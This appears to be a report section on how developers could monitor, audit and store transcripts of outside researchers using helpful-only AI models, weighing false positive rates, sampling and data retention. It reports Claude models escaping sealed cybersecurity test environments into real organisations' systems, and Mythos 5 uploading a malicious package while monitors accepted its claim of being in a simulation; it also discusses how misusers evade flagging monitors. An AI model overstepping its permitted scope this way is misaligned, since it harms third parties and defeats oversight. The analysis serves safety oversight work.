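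Account-level monitoring combines evidence from all of a user's sessions. OpenAI can send an account that reaches a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company looks for signs of malicious intent and patterns such as repeated attempts to build exploits or steady escalation toward harmful requests. It can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access or ban it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra has a stricter refusal setting for users the company considers high risk. A helpful-only model has no refusals to tighten, so a developer would have to turn on blocking classifiers or move the researcher to the public model.

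Counting flags by account can make weak evidence much stronger. At a false positive rate of 1%, an honest researcher with 1,000 transcripts gets about ten flags a month. A misuser gets about 99, of which 90 come from harmful transcripts and nine from ordinary work. Investigating every account with 50 or more flags would find all ten misusers and almost nobody else, even though more than 99% of the individual flags are wrong.

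The method still works, in theory, when the false positive rate is 30%. Honest researchers would then average 300 flags and misusers 360. Random variation would make the two groups' counts overlap, but a limit of 345 flags would pick out eight or nine of the ten misusers along with about ten honest researchers. Reviewers could manage to investigate these 20 or so people, but not to read all 3 million transcripts.

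This calculation assumes that false flags fall evenly on all honest researchers. More realistically, an average false-flag rate of 30% might come from 3,000 red teamers whose transcripts nearly all get flagged and 7,000 other researchers who get hardly any flags. A misuser among the 7,000 would stand out immediately, but one who had joined as a red teamer would have about as many flags as thousands of honest colleagues, so counting flags would not identify them. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where the same work can be defensive or harmful.

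The developer also has to know which requests come from the same person. Researchers often run tests as thousands of separate API requests, and everyone in a laboratory may share one key. OpenAI lets customers who serve many people attach an identifier for each user, so that it can act against one without cutting off the rest. A research programme could give each member a separate key. OpenAI reports that in a different system, which monitors AI agents for exceeding their instructions, it can't link some API requests because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. The developer also has to store transcripts to look for patterns over weeks.

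### Telling research from misuse

The text alone doesn't reveal intent, so a monitor for this kind of access also needs information about the researcher. Developers already use such information to decide whom to exempt from blocking. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that some users could get models without classifier restrictions on their output, after it manually checked their organisation's legitimacy, security practices and compliance with its policies. As part of its programme for biologists, OpenAI reviews what the organisation wants to do. A developer could give this kind of information to the monitor as well as using it for admission.

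If researchers declare a research plan, the monitor could score how well a transcript fits the plan as well as how dangerous it looks. A question about virus cultures would fit the plan of a group testing laboratory troubleshooting, but not that of a group studying how models refuse. Cunningham and colleagues improved their classifier by showing it the request along with the answer, which suggests that context can help, though they did not test research plans.

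A researcher who lies well can declare a plan that covers the misuse, and a monitor that flagged every departure from a plan would also flag legitimate exploratory work. The developer could let researchers update their plans at any time and keep the old versions, so that a reviewer can see whether a researcher changed the plan before or after asking the dangerous questions.

Evaluators who use a fixed list of questions could register it in advance. The FAR.AI team's study of Llama models used 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. Running such a test 100 times would create 28,300 alarming exchanges, but a reviewer would need to read the 283 questions only once to approve them. The monitor could then stop flagging them. If registered questions caused nine in ten of the false flags in the hypothetical programme, excluding them would cut false flags from about 3 million to about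 300,000 and raise precision tenfold, though only to 0.3%.

A misuser could slip real questions into a registered test, so the reviewer has to understand the subject. The exemption should also cover only the exact questions registered, since a weapon maker would most need answers to follow-up questions about a particular failed experiment. Some evaluators will not want to hand over their tests, because a developer could train future models on them. They could register digital fingerprints of the questions instead, which would let the monitor recognise each question when it is asked, but nobody at the developer could check the questions beforehand. Registration does not help red teamers who write each prompt in response to the last answer.

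For a few topics, the developer could block requests from everyone, whatever their plan. The developer would give up some research to rule out the worst uses, as OpenAI does by blocking credential theft and malware deployment even for vetted security professionals. The list has to be short and specific, because if it covered all of virology, researchers who needed a helpful-only model for that work would again get no answers.

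Evaluators can sometimes measure a dangerous ability without touching a blocked topic. To test whether Astra had skills that might help someone design a dangerous virus, OpenAI had both the standard and helpful-only versions predict the results of experiments on viruses that could not reproduce and on viruses that infect bacteria. These substitutes are weaker evidence about the real danger, as OpenAI acknowledges for the test on viruses that could not reproduce. But SecureBio gave the helpful-only Astra a test called Advanced Screening Evasion, whose subject would be an obvious candidate for an always-blocked list. An outside group that needed to run such a test would have to ask for an exception, perhaps for a few days and under direct supervision.

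Comparing a researcher's flags with their own history works better than simply counting them, because the normal number varies between researchers. A jump from five flags a month to 90 is abnormal for an interpretability researcher, even though a red teamer may normally have 900. The monitor can also compare the kinds of request, so a sudden change of subject stands out even if the number of flags stays the same.

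Comparing a researcher's flags with their own history doesn't work for someone who joins the programme to misuse the model, because they have no innocent history, and a careful misuser can evade it by changing direction slowly. The comparison also takes time. Suppose a researcher normally gets 75 flags on 250 transcripts a week, then devotes a tenth of their work to misuse. Their weekly count rises to about 90, but an alarm set at that level would go off by chance for more than 200 of the 10,000 researchers every week. The difference would be much clearer after a month, which may be soon enough to interrupt a biological project but not a cyberattack.

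## How human audits of sampled transcripts add to the monitors

Most flags in a helpful-only programme fall on honest researchers, so someone has to read the flagged transcripts to tell research from misuse. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post who came to favour monitoring had in mind an audit of about 0.1% of transcripts. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how the auditors choose the transcripts.

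### One audit, step by step

Suppose the university biosecurity group has declared that it will test how well the model troubleshoots virus cultures. Each week the developer's software draws some transcripts at random from the whole programme and some from those the monitor has flagged, and this week's sample includes one of the group's transcripts. An AI model summarizes the researcher's requests and the answers. It also lists any requests that seem to fall outside the declared plan and where they occur in the transcript.

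An auditor then reads the plan, the summary and the listed passages. The auditor must know enough virology to see that a question about dying cells is routine but one about keeping virus particles airborne is not. In most audits, the auditor then clears the transcript and notes the reason. Otherwise, the auditor reads more of the same researcher's recent transcripts, because a series of odd questions may be much stronger evidence of misuse than a single one.

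If the doubt remains, the auditor asks the researcher to explain. The auditor should do this by telephone or through the university, because a thief who controls the account would see any message sent to it. Meanwhile, the developer can turn on blocking classifiers for the account. An honest researcher would lose some answers but could continue the project. A laboratory notebook or a supervisor's confirmation may be enough to clear the researcher. If the researcher gives no convincing answer, the developer suspends the account. If the transcripts suggest that someone is preparing an attack, the auditor should refer the case to the authorities without asking the researcher first, because asking would warn the attacker.

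### Microsoft's review of Azure traffic

Microsoft documents how it reviews customers' use of the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud service. Classifiers score prompts and answers for harmful content, and other software looks for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. When these checks suggest abuse, Microsoft may take a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default an AI model reads the sample, a step Microsoft added to its documentation in November 2024. If the AI reviewer is unavailable or not confident enough, an employee may read the sample and confirm or correct the classification under written guidelines.

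Once the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer can usually explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Customers who don't fix it may lose access.

This order makes sense for a cloud service, where harmful content is rare and usually breaks the rules. But Microsoft's human reviewers can see only data that its system has already flagged or linked to a possible pattern of abuse, so they can't discover what the classifiers miss. A research programme that copied this approach would have the same serious gap. Anthropic has a similar default for business customers of its Mythos-class models. Employees can read these customers' stored conversations only through a controlled path, such as a flag.

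Azure's abuse monitoring analyses each customer's resource (the customer's own installation of the service) rather than each person. A separate Microsoft feature ranks individual users by signs of abuse, but it relies on a user label that the customer's software sends with each request.

Microsoft will turn off human review for some Azure customers whose data is highly confidential. Customers can apply only if a Microsoft account team manages them or they belong to an eligible programme, and the criteria may be stricter for some advanced models. Automated review may continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers, but gives no figures. A developer could hardly offer this exemption with a helpful-only model, because its AI reviewer would constantly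 get the kind of ambiguous cases that Azure passes to people.

### What a 0.1% audit catches

The hypothetical programme produces 10 million transcripts a month, so a 0.1% audit covers 10,000. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 1,670 hours, which is a month's work for roughly ten full-time reviewers.

Let *q* be the probability that the auditors catch any one harmful transcript, and *k* the number of harmful transcripts a misuser produces. The auditors miss a single transcript with probability 1 − *q*. If their misses are independent, they miss all *k* with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. Therefore:

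*chance of catching a misuser = 1 − (1 − q)^k*

Each of the ten misusers produces 100 harmful transcripts a month. If the auditors sample evenly from all transcripts and recognise every harmful one they read, *q*, the chance of catching any one harmful transcript, is 0.1%. The chance of catching a given misuser in a month is then 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The ten reviewers, working the whole month, find about one harmful transcript between them. If the misuser continues at the same rate for a year, the chance rises to 70%.

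The auditors can instead draw the whole sample from flagged transcripts. Then *q* is the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of flagged transcripts that the auditors read. If the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it flags about 101,000 transcripts, and the auditors read 9.9% of them. That makes *q* 8.9%, and they almost certainly catch the misuser. If the false positive rate is 30%, the monitor flags 3 million transcripts, and the auditors read only one in 300.

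| Where the 10,000 transcripts come from | Chance of catching one harmful transcript (*q*) | Chance of catching a misuser in a month | Average number of harmful transcripts until the first catch (1 ÷ *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| Flagged transcripts, 1% false positive rate | 8.9% | Over 99.9% | 11 |
| Flagged transcripts, 30% false positive rate | 0.3% | 26% | 333 |

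At the 30% rate, auditors who read flagged transcripts are less than three times as likely to catch a misuser as auditors who read transcripts at random. Hiring enough reviewers to catch a misuser 90% of the time would be expensive, because it would take roughly 75 people to read the required 76,000 or so flagged transcripts a month.

Reducing the false flags is much cheaper. If having evaluators register their fixed tests in advance removed nine in ten false flags, the original ten reviewers would catch a misuser 95% of the time instead of 26%. This assumes the misuser has not registered any harmful questions.

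### Why part of the sample should stay random

These figures depend on the monitor's misses being independent of one another, which they probably aren't. Suppose the monitor has 90% recall because it flags every harmful transcript from nine of ten misusers and none from the tenth, who is probably the most skilled and has found a way of writing that avoids flags. At a 1% false positive rate, auditors who read only flagged transcripts will still catch the nine, but they will never see the tenth's harmful transcripts, however long the misuse continues.

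The auditors could draw 2,000 of their 10,000 transcripts at random from those without flags. With the remaining 8,000, they would still catch an average misuser over 99.9% of the time at a 1% false positive rate, if misses were independent. At a 30% false positive rate, the chance would fall from 26% to 21%. In return, the auditors would gain a 2% chance each month of catching the misuser who avoids flags.

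A 2% chance is poor, and the better reason to read random transcripts is to check whether the monitor is working at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors talked to its models and rated their answers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flags. Auditors who relied on flags would have had nothing to read, and might have concluded that nobody was asking anything dangerous. With a random sample, they could have noticed in their first batch that the transcripts had no monitor records attached.

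However, a random sample of this size is too small to confirm that a monitor works well. In the example, the monitor misses 100 harmful transcripts among about 9.9 million without flags, so a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly contain none. By the three-divided-by-*n* rule, finding none would show only that the harmful share is probably below 0.15%, which still allows for almost 15,000 harmful transcripts a month. To measure recall, the developer would do better to plant transcripts that its own red team has written to look like disguised misuse, which would also test the reviewers.

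The auditors also need a complete list of transcripts to draw from. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its cybersecurity evaluations for cases where a model had reached the open internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. US congressman Casar asked in a follow-up letter what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

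Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search had missed a set with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

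In these cases the models had misbehaved, not the researchers, but an audit of researchers could fail in the same way. A developer could guard against this by checking the list of transcripts against its usage records to find any tokens without a matching transcript. Random sampling is also likely to miss rare events. The incidents involved seven runs, and a 0.1% sample would have had a 0.7% chance of including at least one of them.

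### How accurate the reviewers are

No published study has tested transcript audits on outside researchers or measured how often reviewers recognise misuse by people whose work consists of asking dangerous questions. The evidence on reviewer accuracy comes from related tasks.

The closest example of such an audit is Anthropic's check of its contractors' conversations. After discovering the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in the roughly 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual use but no clearly concerning misuse.

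An AI first reading can evidently save a lot of work, since one person could read 92 transcripts in two days at ten minutes each. But the check is weak evidence that nobody misused the models. Of the 378 red-teaming transcripts from outside Anthropic's own teams, reviewers read 30, and finding no misuse in those is compatible with misuse in up to about a tenth of the whole set. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also admitted that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors at the time, for instance in a red-teaming role. The reviewers read only a small part of the group in which such a person would have been easiest to overlook. In a helpful-only programme, nearly all the alarming transcripts would belong to that group.

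A few contractors misused their position by exploiting a flaw to get an API key and using models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, not from reading transcripts. This may be the same leak that Bloomberg reported in April.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a much smaller study, compared an AI judge's labels for 107 items from chat transcripts with those of one author, who had not seen the AI's labels. The two disagreed on eight items, about 7%, and agreement on the four labelling tasks ranged from 83% to 100%. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, and the tasks did not involve disguised weapons work, which is probably harder to judge.

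Occasional mistakes by auditors would matter little if the monitor were precise. At a 1% false positive rate, the auditors read about nine of each misuser's 100 harmful transcripts a month. Even if they recognised only half of the harmful transcripts they read, they would catch a misuser 99% of the time. The same mistakes would matter more with less help from the monitor. The chance of catching a misuser would fall from 26% to 14% at a 30% false positive rate, and from 9.5% to 5% with a purely random sample.

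Reviewers' mistakes, like the monitor's, tend to be correlated. A reviewer who believes a misuser's cover story in one transcript will probably believe it in later ones. To reduce this correlation, the developer could give each of a researcher's transcripts to a different reviewer and withhold earlier clearances until that reviewer has decided.

Reviewers may also get used to dismissing flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives when checking the company's training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use too long. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Auditors of a helpful-only programme would be under more pressure to dismiss flags, because so few would be correct.

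AI summaries can mislead auditors too. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents, the monitors that read the model's reasoning after the event missed the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted that reasoning. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

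A misuser could provide equally persuasive context by presenting every request as vaccine research. As a precaution, the AI could summarise the requests twice, once with the researcher's explanations and once without, and the transcript could go to a second reviewer if the summaries differ. The auditor should also read the original passages, but nobody can read all of a long agent transcript in ten minutes. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

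Auditors will also sometimes suspect honest researchers. If they wrongly doubt 1% of the legitimate transcripts they read, they will ask questions about roughly 100 honest transcripts a month. Spread evenly over 10,000 researchers, that is one question per person every eight years, which most people would tolerate, but in practice the questions would fall mainly on red teamers. If the monitors have a 1% false positive rate, the sample also contains about 89 harmful transcripts, so nearly half of the auditors' suspicions would be right. If the monitors' rate is 30%, the sample contains only three harmful transcripts, and nearly all the suspicions would be wrong.

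Wrongful suspensions do more damage, since a researcher may lose weeks of work. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the bans. Many wrongly banned people may never have appealed, and mass enforcement against the general public is a poor guide to decisions about vetted researchers. Still, the reversals are a good reason to let suspended researchers appeal to someone other than the auditor who suspended them.

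### Harm that comes before the audit

An auditor reads an answer after the researcher has received it, so an auditor who catches misuse can only warn possible victims, alert the authorities and prevent further use. This may be enough in biology but will often be too late in cybersecurity. If a misuser needs only one harmful answer, *k* is 1 and the chance of catching them is *q*, which is 8.9% in the table's best case.

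The delay can be much longer than the reading takes. The earliest of the first three incidents Anthropic found dated from April 2026, and the fourth dated from January. The company began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and had found the first three by the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the break-in. Before the review, the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

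Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously. The monitor needs a description of the permitted scope, and should end the run and alert a person if the model goes beyond it. A developer could check a researcher's runs against their declared plan in the same way, at least for tests with a clear scope.

Frequent audits also limit how much a misuser can collect. If the auditors wait until the end of the month, the misuser may have all 100 harmful answers before anyone reads the first. With weekly audits, a misuser caught in the first week would have about 25. If the auditors start late, transcripts without flags may also have been deleted already. Anthropic normally deletes its business customers' conversations with Mythos-class models after 30 days.

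Token caps can make audits more effective. Under a cap of 500 transcripts a month, each misuser could still produce all 100 harmful ones, but the same ten reviewers would read twice the share of transcripts. Their chance of catching a misuser would rise from 9.5% to 18% if they read a random sample, and from 26% to 45% if they read flagged transcripts, at the 30% false positive rate.

A cap strict enough to also reduce harmful use makes audits less likely to detect it. If a misuser could produce only ten harmful transcripts a month, a random audit would catch that person just 1% of the time, so the developer would be relying on the cap to prevent harm.

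Human review can stop a first harmful answer only if the developer holds the answer back until someone has read it. This delay could work for an evaluator who runs a fixed list of questions and doesn't need the results at once, but it would ruin a red-teaming session in which each prompt depends on the last answer. Ten reviewers can read only about 10,000 transcripts a month, so the developer would have to limit the delay to a few extremely dangerous topics.

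### Whether the prospect of an audit deters misuse

Audits could also deter people from attempting misuse. There is no direct evidence of this for AI research programmes, but economists have studied it in taxation. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed a field experiment with a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people from both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

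The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks or other third parties had reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters led people to declare significantly more self-reported income, but neither affected third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to deter.

In a research programme, the developer has its own record of every request, much as the Danish authority has an employer's record of wages. But it can't see the purpose of a request, and mostly has to take the researcher's word for it. The Danish results suggest that independent confirmation of the purpose, for instance from a supervisor or a university's biosafety committee, could prevent more dishonesty than additional audits. However, some misusers would have a genuine project as cover, which a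 supervisor would confirm in good faith.

The threat in Denmark was also much stronger than a random 0.1% audit would be. The letters gave recipients at least a 50% chance of being audited, while the random audit has a 9.5% chance of catching a misuser in a given month. Auditing flagged transcripts can raise the odds to the Danish level or higher, but only if the false positive rate is low. It would deter people only if they knew or believed the odds were high. A developer could announce that it audits every member and publish how many it has questioned, without revealing what triggers a flag.

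Most importantly, tax evaders have different motives from people planning an attack. A tax evader weighs some extra money against a penalty and has to file again next year. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need the model only once and may not care about losing access to it. Someone who steals a key puts another person's account at risk instead of their own. Audits are more likely to deter a researcher tempted to satisfy their curiosity, sell some answers or lend a key to a friend. These people may well outnumber committed attackers, and someone with a borrowed key can do as much damage as someone with a stolen one.

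## Storing transcripts for review while protecting confidential research

Monitoring for patterns across many requests and auditing samples later both require stored transcripts. The developer is the obvious party to keep them, but the researchers are testing, and sometimes criticising, its models.

### What storage is for, and what it exposes

Stored traffic is especially useful for detecting stolen keys. A thief with a copied key may send requests that each look normal, so reviewers can detect the theft only by comparing them with the owner's earlier use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists stolen credentials among the company's reasons for storing data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites another case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated parts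 of an operation against roughly 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Audits can require much older transcripts than monitors do. Anthropic discovered the break-ins in its cybersecurity evaluations months after they happened. If the company had deleted the transcripts from those evaluations after 30 days, it could not have searched them.

A transcript of an alignment experiment contains the idea, the method and often the result, months before publication, and the developer employs people who work on the same questions. If the experiment undermines one of the developer's safety claims, the developer could learn of it first and fix the particular examples. Researchers may avoid hostile questions for this reason, even if no employee reads the transcripts.

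Private test sets lose their value if a developer trains on them, because later models may have memorised the answers. Registering only digital fingerprints of the questions keeps them secret only until the test begins, since an evaluator must send the questions to run it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for fear of exposing its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from September 2026. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, but evaluators can't check this, and data can leak even if a developer keeps a promise not to train on it.

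The transcripts of a helpful-only programme would also be dangerous in themselves. The hypothetical programme would hold about 10 million transcripts at any time if it kept them for 30 days, and about 120 million if it kept them for a year. Many would contain answers to questions about pathogens and exploits, so one break-in could do more harm than any one person misusing the model.

Courts can also obtain stored data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites the *New York Times* copyright case, in which a court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

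### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day storage of all prompts and answers for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models substantially more capable than earlier ones that create elevated risk if misused. All the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2 now qualify. To use the new models, organisations with zero data retention had to turn storage on for at least one workspace. Nothing changed for consumer subscribers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

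Software assesses the stored conversations, and by default no employee can read them. If the software flags something, a small set of approved reviewers may open it, and Anthropic records each access in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers can't suppress. Eligible organisations can also supply their own encryption key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the organisation's cloud provider then logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key. The organisation therefore has a record that Anthropic does not control. These logs can deter idle curiosity and help investigate a leak, but a reviewer may still remember an unpublished idea after reading it.

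Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it may keep flagged material for up to two years. This exception covers few conversations at a company whose staff rarely trigger a flag, but in the hypothetical programme, at a false positive rate of 30%, it would cover 3 million transcripts a month, or 72 million after two years, nearly all of them legitimate. An evaluator with a private set of weapons questions would be worst off, because the monitor would flag most of the questions and human reviewers could then read them. A developer that shared a helpful-only model would need a narrower exception, such as deleting a flagged transcript on the normal schedule once an auditor has cleared it.

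### The objections and the September change

Some of the first complaints came from users of Amazon Bedrock, which offers other companies' models through Amazon's cloud division, AWS. InfoQ (2026) described the concern of teams that had chosen Bedrock specifically to keep their data inside AWS. Companies in regulated industries told Anthropic that if it also held their data, they would have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they objected to Anthropic's reviewers seeing their data as well as to Anthropic storing it.

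Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that customers used to zero data retention would dislike its data retention rule, and that it could lose business if competitors did not adopt a similar one. OpenAI was already advertising zero retention that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

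On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement for its data retention requirement and, until the replacement was ready, gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) presents this as a retreat after pushback from enterprises. The interim offer did not include Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, despite the headline. On Bedrock, the offer runs until 31 December, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

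So Anthropic gave up these customers' stored traffic for some months, even though it had called that traffic necessary. It evidently found the risk tolerable for large, known companies using a model with its refusals and classifiers in place. A developer would have less reason to accept that risk for a helpful-only model.

### Two systems that leave transcripts with the customer

Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the transcripts in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's monitoring software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team collects the alert and looks up the conversations in its own storage.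 Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud providers can't review the conversations. On Bedrock, and on the version of Google's service that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the monitoring software itself.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the transcripts stay either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can share the relevant content in an appeal. As the law requires, OpenAI makes one exception and keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

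According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go "directly to the customer". The announcement does not mention whether Anthropic gets a copy or what happens if the customer ignores a flag. Anthropic may well learn something about the flags, because under its older zero-retention agreements it keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Under "Private Retention", it stores the content but doesn't allow human review unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it uses only to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. Safety Retention would suit a helpful-only programme best of OpenAI's arrangements, though it offers researchers the least confidentiality.

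| Arrangement | Who stores transcripts | Who may read them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers, usually after a flag | In force since June |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff | Public beta since November |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff | Available to approved customers |
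| Private Retention | OpenAI | No OpenAI staff, unless the law requires it | OpenAI can apply it to specific customers |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI staff, for flagged content | OpenAI can apply it to specific customers |

The beta of Anthropic's system covers the company's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's service still to come. AWS's documentation for its European cloud describes customer-held storage and keys as planned. OpenAI was testing its system with early customers in August and documented it as an option by late November.

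Both systems also restrict tools that researchers use. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's batch service, which processes large sets of requests together, is closed to new jobs. OpenAI's batch, fine-tuning and evaluation services are not eligible for zero data retention. An evaluator with thousands of test questions could still send them one at a time, but fine-tuning an OpenAI model requires letting the company store the data.

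### What customers have to take on trust

Monitoring software has to decrypt a conversation to read it, even if no employee can read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticised both companies for not explaining how this would work, what would count as a cyberattack, or whether a court could demand logs held on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company. Neither had published an independent audit. OpenAI's documentation has since referred customers to a technical white paper, and Anthropic has documented its system in more detail. Neither company's announcement gives the recall or false positive rate of its monitors, which a research programme would need to know.

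Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers OpenAI's design feasible but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's Chinese trade report *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali suggests two technical remedies: confidential computing, in which a processor shields data from whoever operates the machine, and remote attestation, which gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which software is running. Software updates remain a problem because someone has to inspect each new version of the monitor before the proof is of much use. Tetali also lists appeals and incidents as unsolved problems.

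### When customers review their own flags

Self-review makes sense for a bank because its security team wants to catch the likely culprits, who are thieves and rogue employees. In a research group of four, the reviewer would be the suspect or a close colleague. An independent researcher would receive alerts about their own behavior and could use them to learn what the monitor detects.

The developer could instead make the university its customer and have alerts go to a security office or biosafety committee. This would be better at catching a lone student than at catching a fraudulent institution. Each university would also need reviewers who understand the research, and most would see too few cases to become good at judging them.

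OpenAI's design is safer in this respect because the company can act on an alert without the customer's cooperation. Counting alerts by account might identify some misusers without anyone reading a transcript, but it would miss a misuser who joined as a red teamer and set off the same severe biology alerts as honest colleagues. OpenAI would need to read the transcripts to judge that person, and a malicious customer could send a misleading selection or nothing. The developer could suspend anyone who refuses to share flagged transcripts, but honest researchers would then have confidentiality only until their first serious alert.

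Neither design lets the developer's auditors read a random sample of unflagged transcripts, so they would have trouble discovering what the monitor misses. Anthropic makes customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separate options, so a developer could try letting a university store the transcripts while still requiring human audits. The developer's auditors would see some unpublished work, but the developer would not accumulate a copy of all of it.

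### Having a third party hold the transcripts

AWS already stores transcripts for Anthropic's safety programme, keeping all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic on Bedrock for up to 30 days unless the customer has an exemption. AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag, but AWS does not share the stored data with Anthropic. An evaluator could therefore keep a private test set out of Anthropic's logs by running it on Bedrock, though AWS would have a copy. But this arrangement is for public models and ordinary business traffic. Auditing a helpful-only programme would require reviewers who can distinguish vaccine research from weapons work.

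An independent custodian would suit research better. A government institute such as AISI, or a consortium of universities, could store the transcripts, run the developer's monitor and employ specialist auditors. It would report only confirmed misuse to the developer. The researchers would not be judging themselves, and the developer would not see their findings early. No such custodian appears to exist for helpful-only research. One that served several developers would hold a dangerous collection of answers, so it would need security as good as the developers' own.

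OpenAI is trying a different approach with a few established evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work in a secure environment on the company's premises. This should make it harder for dangerous answers to leak, but it does less to hide the work from OpenAI. A company also could not host thousands of researchers this way.

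### Summaries in place of transcripts

A developer might also learn enough from summaries without opening individual conversations. Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, already produces such summaries for research on how people use Claude. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance a person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the study. The researcher sees only the resulting categories and the percentage of conversations in each. In spring 2026 Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR use the tool on about 250,000 conversations. Some categories revealed violations of Anthropic's rules, and the company passes such aggregated findings to its safeguards team.

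Nobody appears to have used such a tool to supervise outside researchers, and summaries of a whole programme would reveal little. In the hypothetical programme, 250,000 randomly chosen transcripts would contain about 25 harmful ones (0.01%), which could easily go unnoticed within a larger category. A summary for each researcher would be much more informative, because a tenth of each misuser's transcripts are harmful. It would also be less private, since a list of one person's topics can reveal an unpublished project.

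The summaries can also be wrong. During the pilot, some questions that had worked on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. An auditor who saw "methods of dispersal" in a researcher's summary would still need to read the transcripts before suspending the researcher.

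## Contracts and rules for outside evaluators

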